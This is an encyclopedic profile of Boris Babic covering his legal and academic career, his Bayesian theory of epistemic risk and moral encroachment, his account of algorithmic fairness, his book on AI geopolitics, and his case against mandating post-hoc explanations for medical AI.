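# Boris Babic: career and work in philosophy, statistics and the regulation of medical AI

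## Education, university posts and present role

Boris Babic is a philosopher, statistician and lawyer at the University of Hong Kong (HKU). He writes about probability and belief, the fairness of algorithmic decisions, and how governments should regulate AI in medicine. HKU's Institute of Data Science lists him as a member and an associate professor of philosophy, with a secondary post in the law faculty. He is also associate director of IDEAS, the institute's centre on ethics, AI and society, and an occasional visiting professor at the business school INSEAD.

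Babic's philosophical work draws on Bayesian inference, the use of Bayes' rule to revise a prior probability in the light of data. Suppose 1 patient in 100 has a disease, and a test catches 90% of cases but also flags 9% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive then has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones that most positive results are false alarms. Babic's writing on medicine is largely about black-box models, which are predictive models whose workings people cannot follow, such as deep neural networks. Babic opposes requiring developers to explain these models after the fact, and has worked with several co-authors on how regulators should monitor medical algorithms once they are on sale. The regulator is usually the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, including software, in the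 United States.

### From litigation to statistics

Babic took a BA at York University in Toronto and a law degree, cum laude, at Harvard, then became a trial lawyer at Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan in Los Angeles. The clients included Samsung, Google, Mattel and DreamWorks Animation. On a personal website, Babic says he spent much of that time on the "doll wars", the litigation between Mattel, which makes Barbie, and MGA, which makes the rival Bratz dolls. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of the business school INSEAD, he also represented institutional investors in securities cases arising from the 2008 financial crisis. INSEAD also lists Kirkland & Ellis in New York as a former employer, but the Hong Kong biographies do not. None of these accounts gives years for his legal career, though the crisis cases suggest that at least part of it came after 2008.

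Babic then went to graduate school at the University of Michigan, where he earned a master's degree in statistics and a PhD in philosophy. In *The Middle Powers’ Stag Hunt*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Policy Prompt, he recalled not knowing how law, philosophy and statistics would ever combine. As a lawyer he had worked in intellectual property, which seemed at the time to have nothing to do with machine learning. The one long-standing connection was the legal literature on how courts should use statistical evidence when judging guilt, but he thought of the three subjects as more or less separate interests.

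The date of Babic's doctorate is uncertain, as HKU's research repository gives no years for his degrees. The PhD came before a postdoctoral fellowship at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which was followed by INSEAD. Babic had moved to Singapore by 2019, so the doctorate almost certainly dates from that year or earlier. The repository also lists a B.Sc. and an M.A. from Michigan that the other biographies leave out. An M.A. on the way to a PhD is routine, but the B.Sc. is harder to explain, given the BA from York, and may be a clerical error.

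Babic thinks the three subjects came together at Caltech. He told Policy Prompt that computer scientists and statisticians there had begun to ask ethical questions about the decisions of machine learning systems, with almost no philosophers among them. Explaining what makes a decision unfair takes philosophical analysis. Someone then has to write the chosen definition of fairness into an optimisation problem, as a constraint the algorithm must satisfy while optimising for its main goal. Often the algorithm satisfies the definition but its decisions unexpectedly turn out badly in some other way. For instance, a lender might force an algorithm to approve two groups at equal rates and find that it now makes more mistakes about one of them.

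A statute that forbids intentional discrimination is awkward to apply to an algorithm, because an algorithm has no prejudices. Lawyers therefore need another way to judge what it does.

Babic, recalling all this seven years later, dates it to "2019-ish". The date is loose, since he also moved to Singapore that year, but it fits his publications reasonably well. By 2020 he was writing about policy for medical machine learning.

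### INSEAD, Toronto and Hong Kong

Babic was a tenure-track assistant professor of decision sciences at INSEAD, in both France and Singapore. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Babic's research there covered the role of risk in statistical inference, the regulation of medical machine learning and the adoption of AI by large organisations. At the business school, Babic took up more applied questions and had colleagues to work on them with.

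The most important of these partnerships is with Theodoros Evgeniou, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen. Evgeniou is a professor at INSEAD with a background in machine learning. Cohen teaches health law and bioethics at Harvard Law School, where Gerke, another health law scholar, was a research fellow when the four began to write together. They were publishing as a group by 2020, the year of the earliest joint paper in HKU IDS's selection of ten Babic publications. The whole group wrote four of the ten, and Cohen co-wrote a fifth. They wrote for managers as well as scientists. In an article for INSEAD's magazine, they called for closer regulation of diagnostic apps on phones and other devices, even those that offer no advice or treatment.

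Babic also kept working on statistics. The same selection includes a 2021 paper on noisy statistical evidence, written with Anil Gaba, Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler for a philosophy of science journal, and a paper on coherence and luck that Babic wrote alone that year.

Babic then moved to the University of Toronto, his first professorship in both philosophy and statistics. The university's *New Faculty* page is undated, but it also introduces Chris Fraser, who taught in Hong Kong until 2021, so Babic must have arrived around that year. He was also a fellow of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the university's centre on technology and society. Babic described his main research interests as the law, ethics and policy of AI, including privacy, transparency and bias, and Bayesian inference and decision making. His Bayesian topics included epistemic risk (how exposed a degree of belief is to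 error, given how much each kind of error matters) and ways of combining several people's probabilities. His Toronto faculty profile lists similar interests, with the foundations of Bayesian statistics first and algorithmic decision making second.

Babic moved to Hong Kong in autumn 2023, at first on leave from Toronto. HKU's repository still lists Babic as an assistant professor at Toronto on leave. INSEAD lists that job as a past position and a courtesy associate professorship at Toronto as a current one. HKU probably wrote its repository entry at the time of the move and has not revised it since.

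The sources disagree more substantially about who leads the AI & Humanity Lab, an HKU research group on the philosophy of AI. INSEAD says Babic does, but HKU IDEAS names Herman Cappelen, a chair professor of philosophy, as director of both the Lab and IDEAS. Babic's personal website has only "one of the principal investigators". INSEAD's description is probably imprecise, since HKU is the better authority on who runs its own laboratories and Babic's wording agrees with HKU's.

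### Agents and liability

In Hong Kong, Babic's research has moved from algorithms that predict to systems that act. In HKU's *AI Agency* project, he wants to build a single philosophical theory of agency for AI systems, using statistics and law as well as philosophy. He asks whether the novelty of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) is technical at all or mainly social, and what could count as the agent in a system spread over many parts. The law already treats a company as a person for some purposes, an acknowledged fiction, and Babic asks whether the same device would work for an artificial agent.

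Babic planned five or six journal papers. "All Learning is Generative" and a paper on the distributed nature of AI had target dates in the third quarter of 2025. A paper on personhood and liability was to follow in early 2026, and work on consciousness, hallucination and deception during the rest of that year. He also intended to pitch an article to the *Harvard Business Review* and hold an event for industry. Under "Research Outcome", HKU lists target dates but no finished papers, and the funding, from a seed fund for staff, is still "pending".

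Babic's remarks on Policy Prompt suggest where the work on liability is heading. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people install themselves and that needs wide permissions to do much. He argued that the EU's AI Act took shape when the worry was about large corporations running expensive closed models without people's knowledge, a problem for which transparency and consent are natural remedies. OpenClaw is already transparent and its users have consented to everything, yet it can do a great deal of unanticipated harm, some of it across borders. Babic therefore expects the Act and most national laws to help little here. Lawsuits come too late to prevent the damage. He would prefer international institutions with their own means of mediation and arbitration.

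The example is a good argument against relying on openness and consent alone, but a weaker one against the Act as a whole, which also gives developers duties that don't depend on users' consent. Babic was speaking without preparation, and judging the Act would require examining each of those duties.

The AI & Humanity Lab held two events on more speculative subjects in autumn 2025. The programme for its *AI Welfare* symposium on 19 September listed Babic as one of five critics of a forthcoming book by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, two researchers at Google, on whether AI systems could have a welfare of their own. *Who's Afraid of AGI?*, on 9 October, was a panel on artificial general intelligence with Babic, Brian Wong and Simon Goldstein of HKU and Maximilian Kiener of Hamburg University of Technology. The Lab announced that the panel would discuss what AGI is, whether it would be dangerous,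 whether it is coming soon, and whether the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 was good or bad news about the timing. The Lab did not publish the panellists' answers, and the title does not show whether Babic is optimistic or alarmed about superintelligence.

### Geopolitics

Wong, a political philosopher, also co-wrote a short book with Babic, *Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, for Cambridge University Press. They presented it on 28 April at the AI & Humanity Lab's *AI Governance Workshop* (2026). The Lab called the book forthcoming, although the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Thailand had already hosted a launch on 25 February, titled *The geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2026). The podcast's hosts also described the book as recently published. All these sources date it to 2026.

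Part of the book is about responsibility. As Wong explained to Policy Prompt, one approach traces each harm to identifiable people and holds them liable. That works for an engineer who deliberately trains a racist chatbot. But when many people contributed and few understood what they were doing, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the harm, such as a junior official who signed off on the software. The political theorist Iris Marion Young proposed instead that everyone connected to an injustice shares a duty to put it right, and nobody is blamed. Wong and Babic think this lets powerful people off too easily. They want to combine the two approaches and add structural reforms that give companies an incentive to take responsibility.

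The book's other main argument is that AI competition between the United States and China is better modelled as a stag hunt, an example from game theory, than as a race. A race has a finish line and a prize, and a country that is bound to come second does better not to run. Babic sees nothing like this in AI. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose, for illustration, that half a stag is worth 3, a rabbit is worth 1, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to rabbits gets 1 instead of 3. If both hunt rabbits, a hunter who switches to the stag gets 0 instead of 1. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter can do better by changing course alone. With these numbers, the stag is the better bet if the chance that the other hunter will join in is above one in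 three.

Babic thinks states are now in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, each settling for a small gain alone instead of cooperating for a larger one. In his view, moving them to the better equilibrium takes politics, and mathematics cannot do it. He told the podcast's hosts that middle powers face the same coordination problem, and that he did not know whether pointing out their shared interests would solve it.

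Whether the stag hunt is the right model depends on the payoffs. If the leading country could use its lead to stay ahead, hunting alone might be its best choice whatever the others did, and the model would be wrong. Babic replies that the mathematics and statistics behind AI are common knowledge, so there are no secrets to guard as there were with nuclear weapons. He grants that countries differ in resources, but doubts that hoarding them is in anyone's interest. His example is a statement by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that it would refuse papers from institutions on a US restricted list. He says the United States would only be cutting itself off from other people's best research. His argument is convincing for the exchange of research, but less so for chips and energy, where what one country uses another cannot. He himself thinks the scale of modern AI has brought geopolitics into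 those areas.

### Language models and mathematics

Babic's seminar of 25 September 2026, HKU IDS's *LLM Math* (2026), went back to inference. Large language models learn inductively, by generalising from a great many examples. Mathematics asks for deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Babic acknowledges the models' "striking achievements" in mathematics and logic, but argues that an engine built mostly for induction will go on failing in ways one can predict. Its reasoning is fragile, it is unstable in how it parses a problem, it handles numbers poorly, and it depends on external tools. The cure he proposes is a guarantee that comes from the algorithm itself. A model might learn the rules directly, programmers might code them by hand, or the model might outsource the work. (HKU IDS also ties the seminar to a paper by Qingpeng Zhang on the predictability of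 complex systems. Zhang was the moderator, and the note looks like a leftover from some other event.)

If a separate program checks every step of a model's proof, the proof is valid however the model found it, even though induction does not guarantee valid deduction. Babic's list is a reason to distrust a model's unchecked reasoning, but a poor guide to which theorems it can prove. Someone who only wants the theorem may not mind the dependence on external tools. The abstract also doesn't make clear how outsourcing, as a guarantee, would differ from that dependence.

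## Belief, risk of error and fairness

Babic argues throughout his philosophical papers that evidence alone does not settle how strongly a person should believe something, because people can reasonably disagree about which mistakes are worse. Babic first developed this position in a Michigan dissertation, *Foundations of Epistemic Risk*. The directory PhilPeople dates the dissertation to 2018 but the PhD to 2017. The dissertation was inspired by the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought of research as an economy in which reducing error has to be worth the resources it takes.

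### Measuring the risk in a belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Philosophers measure how far a credence is from the truth with a scoring rule, which assigns it a penalty depending on whether the statement is true or false. The best known scoring rule is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. It gives a credence of p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the statement is true and p² if it is false. A credence of 0.8 in rain therefore gets a penalty of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. For a credence of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 either way.

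Babic, in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* (2019), calls the credence with equal penalties risk-free, by analogy with insurance, since its holder knows the outcome in advance. Any other credence is a gamble, with a chance of a lower penalty and a chance of a higher one. To measure the gamble, Babic adds up the gap between the two penalties all the way from the risk-free credence, p*, to the credence in question:

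R(p) = ∫ |s₁(t) − s₀(t)| dt, with t running between p* and p.

Here s₁ is the penalty if the statement is true and s₀ is the penalty if it is false. Under the Brier score, the integral equals (p − 0.5)², so a credence of 0.8 has a risk of 0.09 and a credence of 0.9 has a risk of 0.16.

This risk is closely tied to expected inaccuracy. A person with credence p expects a penalty of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1, so someone with a credence near either extreme expects a small penalty but receives a large one if wrong. Risk and expected penalty therefore always add up to 0.25. Babic proves that the sum is constant for any smooth scoring rule that is strictly proper, meaning that people always expect the lowest penalty from the credence they hold. The expected penalty is also a general form of entropy, the measure of uncertainty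 in information theory.

The Brier score treats both kinds of error alike, but Babic sees no reason why everyone should treat them that way. A weather forecaster would much rather raise a false alarm about a tornado than miss one. To model this attitude, he uses a rule from the philosopher James Joyce, with a penalty of (1 − p)³ if the statement is true and p²(3 − 2p)/2 if it is false. The penalty is then 1 for a credence of 0 in a true statement, but only 0.5 for a credence of 1 in a false one. The risk-free credence moves to 0.42.

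A forecaster who dreads missing a tornado, and has no evidence either way, should presumably lean towards expecting one, so a credence of 0.42 is an odd result. It arises because Joyce's rule is harsher on missed truths only at low credences. At 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 if the statement is false and 0.125 if it is true. The example is therefore a poor model of the forecaster, though it does show that attitudes to error can move the safest credence away from 0.5.

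Under the principle of indifference, usually credited to Laplace, people with no relevant evidence should give every possibility the same probability. On Babic's account, this minimises risk only for people who think all the errors are equally bad. Because that is a value judgement, the principle would not be the neutral starting point many philosophers consider it to be. People with other attitudes to error would minimise risk by starting with different probabilities, so there is a family of indifference principles.

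Richard Pettigrew of the University of Bristol sets out a rival theory in a 2022 book, arguing that a scoring rule cannot accommodate attitudes to risk. If the rule is strictly proper, every credence looks best to the person who holds it, so thinking about risk could never give that person a reason to prefer another. He instead puts risk in the decision rule for picking a prior (the probabilities a person starts from), as the weight the person gives to the best and worst outcomes. Babic (2025), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, a review of the book, replies that his own measure is for evaluating beliefs, not for choosing them. One can rank several credences by risk even though each looks best to the person who holds it. He adds that a method for choosing beliefs would presuppose that people can choose what to believe, which he doubts.

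I think the reply answers Pettigrew's argument, but it is hard to reconcile with Babic's use of the theory elsewhere to pick out priors. If nobody chooses their beliefs, the theory can imply that a person with a morally cautious prior isn't irrational, but not that anyone should adopt one.

All of this assumes people whose credences obey the laws of probability. Real people's often don't, and some philosophers hold that they should at least come close. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021), Babic doubts that coming close works once people start learning. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.10 to a positive test result, but only 0.04 to "positive and ill" and 0.04 to "positive and healthy". Those two should add up to 0.10, so there is a gap of 0.02. If the test is positive, Bayes' rule divides both by 0.10, leaving credences of 0.4 in illness and 0.4 in health. These should add up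 to 1, so the gap has grown to 0.2. A negative result might have left no gap at all, so how coherent the person ends up depends partly on luck.

### When statistics seem to demand an unfair belief

In 2011 the philosopher Tamar Gendler concluded that where crime rates differ between racial groups, nobody can be both perfectly rational and fair. She called this "the sad conclusion". Babic and the philosopher Zoë Johnson King, who have written three papers together on these questions, argue in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* (2019) that Gendler was wrong. In their main example, you read a sound study of 500 women who work at universities, which finds that 30% are faculty and 70% are administrative assistants. You then meet Mary, who is about to start work at the local university. How confident should you be that she is a member of the faculty?

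Many philosophers would say 0.3, on the principle that a credence should match the observed frequency when there is no other evidence. Babic and Johnson King reply that no coherent person can follow this principle exactly. A prior acts like a number of imagined earlier observations, which Bayes' rule adds to the real ones. The only prior that adds nothing has an infinite total probability, and probabilities must total 1. They are right, but this alone need not change the answer much. Someone who starts with one imagined woman in each job moves from 150 out of 500 to 151 out of 502, or 0.301.

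Most of the work is done by attitudes to error. Suppose you think it worse to underestimate Mary than to overestimate her, and your risk-free credence is 0.7. Babic and Johnson King give you a prior equivalent to 300 imagined faculty members and 100 imagined assistants. The study adds 150 and 350, which makes 450 of each and a credence of 0.5. A reader who regards the errors as about equally bad ends up at 0.31. Both have obeyed every rule of rational belief, and so, the authors conclude, morality can favour one of them without any conflict. They say that someone who insists on weighing the errors equally in such a case is not irrational, just "a jerk". (Their prior actually averages 0.75. With an average of 0.7, it would take 500 imagined women to reach 0.5.)

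The moral attitude fixes the average of the prior but not its weight. A prior of 7 imagined faculty members and 3 assistants also averages 0.7, but it leads to 0.31, the same result as for the even-handed reader. Reaching 0.5 requires hundreds of imagined women, and an aversion to underestimating Mary doesn't explain why there should be so many.

The authors don't think every attitude to error is permissible, but they leave open where the boundary lies. With enough evidence, even their cautious reader will come to expect that Mary is an assistant. They also point out that refusing to assume someone is an assistant can imply that something is wrong with being one.

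### More data and noisy data

Babic then helped to write the main objection to this argument, which is that the room for moral choice shrinks as the data grow. Statisticians write a prior of this kind as Beta(a, b), with a imagined successes and b imagined failures. After x successes in n trials, the estimate is (a + x)/(a + b + n). If one person starts from Beta(1,1) and another from Beta(10,10), which responds more slowly to data, their estimates after 7 successes in 10 trials are 0.67 and 0.57. After 700 successes in 1,000 trials, both estimates are 0.70.

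Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2021), in *Normativity, Epistemic Rationality, and Noisy Statistical Evidence*, calculate how strong a prior must be to keep the estimate above 0.5 despite the study's evidence. If the prior is equivalent to a imagined cases for and b against, and x of the n women studied count for, then a − b has to exceed n − 2x. If the study had covered 100,000 women with the same proportions, a prior averaging 0.7 would need more than 100,000 imagined women. Someone with a very strong prior can learn little from new evidence. A person who starts with 1,000 imagined heads and 1,000 imagined tails, then sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row, puts the chance of heads at only 0.52.

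Their alternative is to question the data. In their example, a study of 100,000 women in junior banking jobs finds that evaluators rated 30% of them talented. Evaluators may have underrated some of the others, through bias or because the women faced obstacles that men did not. If θ is the true share of talented women and λ is the share of talented women wrongly rated as untalented, the study measures only θ(1 − λ). A result of 0.3 is consistent with a true share of 0.3 and no errors, or a true share of 0.5 and an error rate of 0.4. More evaluations would not show which is correct.

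The model uses modest priors, Beta(7,3) for talent and Beta(3,7) for the error rate. After all 100,000 records, the estimate of θ is about 0.55, compared with 0.30 in a model without noise. The noisy records together provide about as much information as four accurate ones. Even with an expected error rate of only 6%, they provide about as much as 117.

This defence is better than the earlier one because it rests on a factual claim that people can investigate, that evaluators underrate women. But a reader with good reason to think the evaluations are accurate will end up near 0.3. The authors accept that their model can't guarantee a comfortable answer, and they count this as an advantage because real differences between groups ought to be detectable. The answer also depends on what "talented" means. They define θ as the share of women who would succeed under the same conditions as men, which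 may differ from the share who will succeed at the bank as it is.

*Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty* (Babic and Johnson King, 2023) examines moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations can affect what it is rational to believe, in cases where it is unclear which error we morally ought to avoid. For example, a student tells you that a classmate sexually assaulted her. One norm is to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, and another is to believe the victim. Suspending judgement isn't neutral, because it also fails the student. Babic and Johnson King propose a Bayesian model in which people spread their credence over how much each norm matters. In this model, people who are completely unsure often behave like people who don't care, a vice the paper calls "moral spinelessness". Moral convictions have more influence on people who are bolder about them, or more sceptical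 of their evidence. This scepticism needs some independent justification, or it becomes an excuse for ignoring unwelcome facts.

### Fairness as concern for people

Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, extend these ideas from beliefs to decisions. They hold that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups relative to one another, not on each group's outcomes. They represent this concern in the utility function, which describes how good or bad the decision-maker considers each result. The economist Gary Becker had similarly treated an employer's prejudice as a preference, shown by what the employer will give up to avoid hiring certain people. Babic and Johnson King also draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that resentment and indignation are responses to a lack of goodwill towards oneself or others.

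Unequal concern for people can lead to unequal decision thresholds. A lender who considers an unpaid loan three times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.75. If the lender cares only half as much about wrongly refusing people from one group, the threshold for that group rises to about 0.86. Its members then have to be more likely to repay to get the same loan, and they have reason to resent that.

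A more common approach in computer science defines fairness as equal error rates, which can conflict with Babic and Johnson King's view. Suppose half the people in group A have a 0.8 chance of repaying and half have a 0.4 chance, while in group B 20% have a 0.8 chance and 80% have a 0.4 chance. A lender who uses the 0.75 threshold for everyone will refuse a third of the people in A who would have repaid, and two thirds of those in B. This is unfair to B by the standard of equal error rates, but Babic and Johnson King see the single threshold as a sign of equal concern. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), a paper on which defendants to detain before trial, proves that the best way to satisfy several common fairness criteria is to use different thresholds for different races. Babic and Johnson King would ordinarily take such different thresholds as evidence of unfairness.

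Their account explains well why unequal error rates needn't involve ill will, but thresholds are an imperfect guide to how much a decision-maker cares about each group. If people in one group have nowhere else to borrow, wrongly refusing them a loan hurts them more, so a lender who cared equally about everyone would set a lower threshold for them. Equal thresholds can also hide a problem in the data. An employer who applies one standard to everyone, using records that understate women's ability, will turn away too many talented women even while caring equally about women and men.

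## The case against requiring AI to explain itself

People who suspect that an algorithm has treated them unfairly usually want to know how it reached its decision, and lawmakers have increasingly wanted developers to explain this. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that regulators should not make such explanations a condition of selling medical AI. They object to explanations that a second algorithm produces after the first has made its prediction, because they expect these to add little understanding and to mislead some of the doctors who read them.

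### Explainable and interpretable AI

The argument depends on the difference between interpretable and explainable AI, terms that many people use interchangeably. An interpretable model is simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. If a risk score adds two points for smoking and one for each decade over 50, anyone can see why a 70-year-old smoker scores 4. Explainable AI, as Babic and his co-authors use the term, still relies on a black box for every prediction but adds a second, simpler model. Developers fit this second model to the black box's predictions, not to the original patient data, and use it to report which features seem to have mattered.

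One of the best known methods is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain one prediction, LIME runs many altered versions of the case through the black box and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

Here f is the black box, L measures how badly g matches f near the case, π defines what counts as near, and Ω penalizes complexity. Babic and Cohen (2023) point out in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, published in the *Minnesota Law Review*, that mathematics alone does not determine the choice of L, π or Ω, so one prediction can have several explanations.

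Suppose a black-box model multiplies two risk factors, x and y. For a patient at (1,1), the linear explanation is x + y − 1. It matches the model's output of 1 at that point and stays accurate nearby. At (1.1, 1.1), the model gives 1.21 and the explanation gives 1.2. At (2,2), however, the model gives 4 and the explanation gives 3. A patient at (2,2) would get a different explanation, 2x + 2y − 4, in which each factor counts for twice as much, and neither explanation shows that the model multiplies the factors.

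### Why the authors doubt the benefits

A simple model can't match a black box in every case, or it could replace the black box. Its explanations may therefore not reflect how the black box reached its output. Babic, Gerke and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", in which doctors wrongly believe they understand the black box better.

They also doubt that explanations will build trust, because changing a few pixels of an image can produce a very different explanation that even experts can't account for. A doctor who noticed this would have good reason to question the device. They don't expect explanations to help much with accountability either. Investigators who rely on an approximate reason for a mistake may look in the wrong place, and many modern systems combine several black boxes, each of which would need its own approximation.

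Explanations may also do harm, because doctors can work them into a story that fits what they already believed and become overconfident. If regulators allowed only models that a simple model can approximate well, they might also exclude the most accurate models for images and genetic data. The authors do not object to researchers using explanations to generate hypotheses.

The *Science* article reports no original experiments, but there is good evidence for part of its case. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Researchers compared the maps for a trained network with those for an untrained one with random settings, and often found little difference. Others later got the same result with medical images. Grote adds that the maps can still reveal glaring faults, such as a Covid detector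 that relies on markers printed on the X-ray. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) made a related argument in *The Lancet Digital Health* a few months after the *Science* article.

### Guidance, real reasons and blame

Babic and Cohen extend the argument beyond medicine. They hold that a legally required explanation should help people decide what to do next, give the actual reasons for the decision, and support judgements such as blame. In their view, the prevailing methods often do none of these.

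Their main example is an imaginary law school that admits students on their college grades (GPA, up to 4.0) and their score on the LSAT, an entrance test with a maximum of 180. On invented data for 150 applicants, a linear model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. With a linear model, the school could publish a simple rule, such as admitting anyone for whom LSAT/100 + GPA/2 is above 3.5. An applicant with an LSAT of 160 would then know she needs a GPA above 3.8. The network has no such formula. If the school explains it with a straight line fitted around the average applicant, someone with an LSAT of 175 will conclude that a GPA of about 3.0 is enough, when she actually needs at least 3.4.

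LIME would fit a new line for that applicant. Babic and Cohen reply that this only makes the problem more obvious, because two rejected applicants may compare explanations and find that each one's rule would have admitted the other. They call such explanations insincere by design. In their analogy, a prisoner asks a court clerk why the judge denied parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma. The clerk gives that as the reason, but might equally have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts.

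The analogy understates what LIME can do. The clerk has only the morning's records, but LIME can rerun the model with a feature changed. If the model ignores T-shirts, changing their colour will make no difference to the output, and LIME should give colour little or no weight. In the example of the two risk factors, both formulas are accurate for small changes to the patients they describe, and would mislead only if either were presented as the rule the model follows. A local explanation can therefore give some guidance, though it may not help an applicant who needs to improve a lot.

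The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield questions whether people need the actual reason for an algorithm's decision. On her view, a bank that refuses a loan owes the applicant a legitimate justification, such as a low income, even if something else drove the algorithm's score. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a racist judge who sentences Black defendants more harshly and always cites their lack of remorse, a ground the judge never uses against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, but the pattern is discriminatory. Babic and Cohen accept that human judges often don't know their own motives, so the law can't require judges to disclose them. But developers can choose a model whose reasons anyone can inspect, so the law can require more of algorithms.

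This is a good reply to the idea that any legitimate reason is enough. But comparing sentences across racial groups would also expose the judge, even if no one knew the judge's motives.

Babic and Cohen only sketch the argument about blame, which is in line with Babic's work on fairness and resentment. If a patient gets a low priority for a kidney transplant and the explanation lists gender as a factor, the patient may resent the algorithm as sexist even if gender played no part.

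### The price of a simple model

Interpretable models avoid these problems, but Babic and Cohen do not argue for requiring them everywhere. A developer limited to simple models has fewer to choose from, so the best of them may be less accurate than the best model of any kind. Sometimes no accuracy is lost. For example, a model with three rules predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in criminal justice. A loss is more likely with images and genetic data, which can involve millions of inputs that mean little individually.

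They would therefore make interpretable models the default, and allow a black box where there is evidence that it suits the task better. In criminal justice and the allocation of scarce organs, they would give up accuracy, "perhaps even a lot" of it, for the sake of openness. The *Science* article similarly accepts a black box for detecting abnormal heart rhythms, but prefers an interpretable model for deciding who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines.

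Grote doubts that regression models or decision trees can match deep learning on medical images, and sees more promise in neural networks with interpretable parts. One such network reads mammograms by comparing suspicious areas with typical examples. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, radiologists scored 0.91 and the network about 0.84. It is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done, so the example doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by making a network interpretable. Grote still favours interpretable design, preferring a model that performs steadily in every setting to one that excels in some and fails badly in others.

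### Trials and appeals

Babic, Gerke and colleagues want regulators to look at how a device performs when its intended users operate it, rather than require explanations. They also want more clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They compare medical AI to prescription drugs, which many doctors trust because the FDA and other experts have examined them, even if the doctors don't know the details of the trials. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, since the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract.

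The *Science* paper also suggests letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. LIME does much the same thing automatically and then summarises the results. Users who do it by hand see the model's real outputs, though they can try only a few changes.

Grote objects to the comparison with drugs because an algorithm's results carry over less reliably from one place to another than a drug's do. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images it could not grade. One successful trial is therefore not enough, and Babic and his co-authors have separately argued that devices should be monitored while in use.

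In *How AI can learn from the law* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2023), Cohen, Babic and colleagues propose that people review individual decisions only on appeal. The algorithm would decide first, and a person would step in only if someone affected objected, whereas many organisations have a person check every output. Reviewing only appeals would save experts' time and let patients raise facts the model lacks. For example, an algorithm for allocating kidneys may take account of distance, but a human reviewer could recognise that Hawaii is remote enough to need an exception.

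The authors borrow other features from the courts. Reviewers might correct only clear errors about whether a spot on an X-ray needs a second look, but decide questions of fairness afresh. Considering many appeals together could reveal a bias that no single case shows. One hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their needs, and so recommended too little help for Black patients, whose care had cost less at the same level of need. Fees could discourage frivolous appeals, and free assistants could help patients who would struggle to appeal alone.

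Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing designs of this kind. Appeals suit the allocation of scarce resources better than diagnosis, because people who are denied a resource know it, while a patient whose cancer the algorithm missed does not know there is anything to appeal. Even people who know they were denied will find it hard to appeal without knowing why.

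Reviewers may also defer to the algorithm. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. When the AI was wrong, verdicts given before people saw its assessment were closer to the testimony than those given afterwards. An appeals body could reduce this deference by hiding the algorithm's decision until the reviewer has reached a view.

In a May interview with the HKU Bulletin (2025), Babic applied the same thinking to computer vision. He said people should accept that these systems recognise images quite differently from human brains, and focus on whether they improve decisions. In sensitive uses such as criminal procedure, he said, they should also work about equally well for all relevant groups. He wanted more attention to liability, which is hard to assign when a car's decision depends on several companies' systems and data. He also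 worried about how companies use the data they collect. For instance, insurers might use driving records or medical scans to set premiums.

### What the critics say

When the *Science* article appeared, Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin* collected responses from experts in Germany and Austria. Peter Dabrock, a theologian and former chair of the German Ethics Council, said the article had invented a straw man, because researchers don't draw such a sharp line between explainable and interpretable AI. He is right that usage varies, and Babic and Cohen later acknowledged that many people use "explainable AI" more broadly. But after-the-fact explanations have the same weaknesses whatever they are called.

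Dabrock's more serious point is that a human being must be able to justify the decision to the patient, whatever the algorithm decided. Andreas Holzinger of the Medical University of Graz added that doctors, who can be held personally liable, won't trust a system whose errors nobody can trace. This is a strong argument against unexplained black boxes, but it gives less support to using LIME, because LIME may not trace the error correctly.

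Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at Bamberg, found the article's arguments plausible and agreed that explanations can lead people to approve decisions without question. But she favours combining interpretable models with explanations. A system could, for example, show a doctor the most similar case that would have received a different diagnosis.

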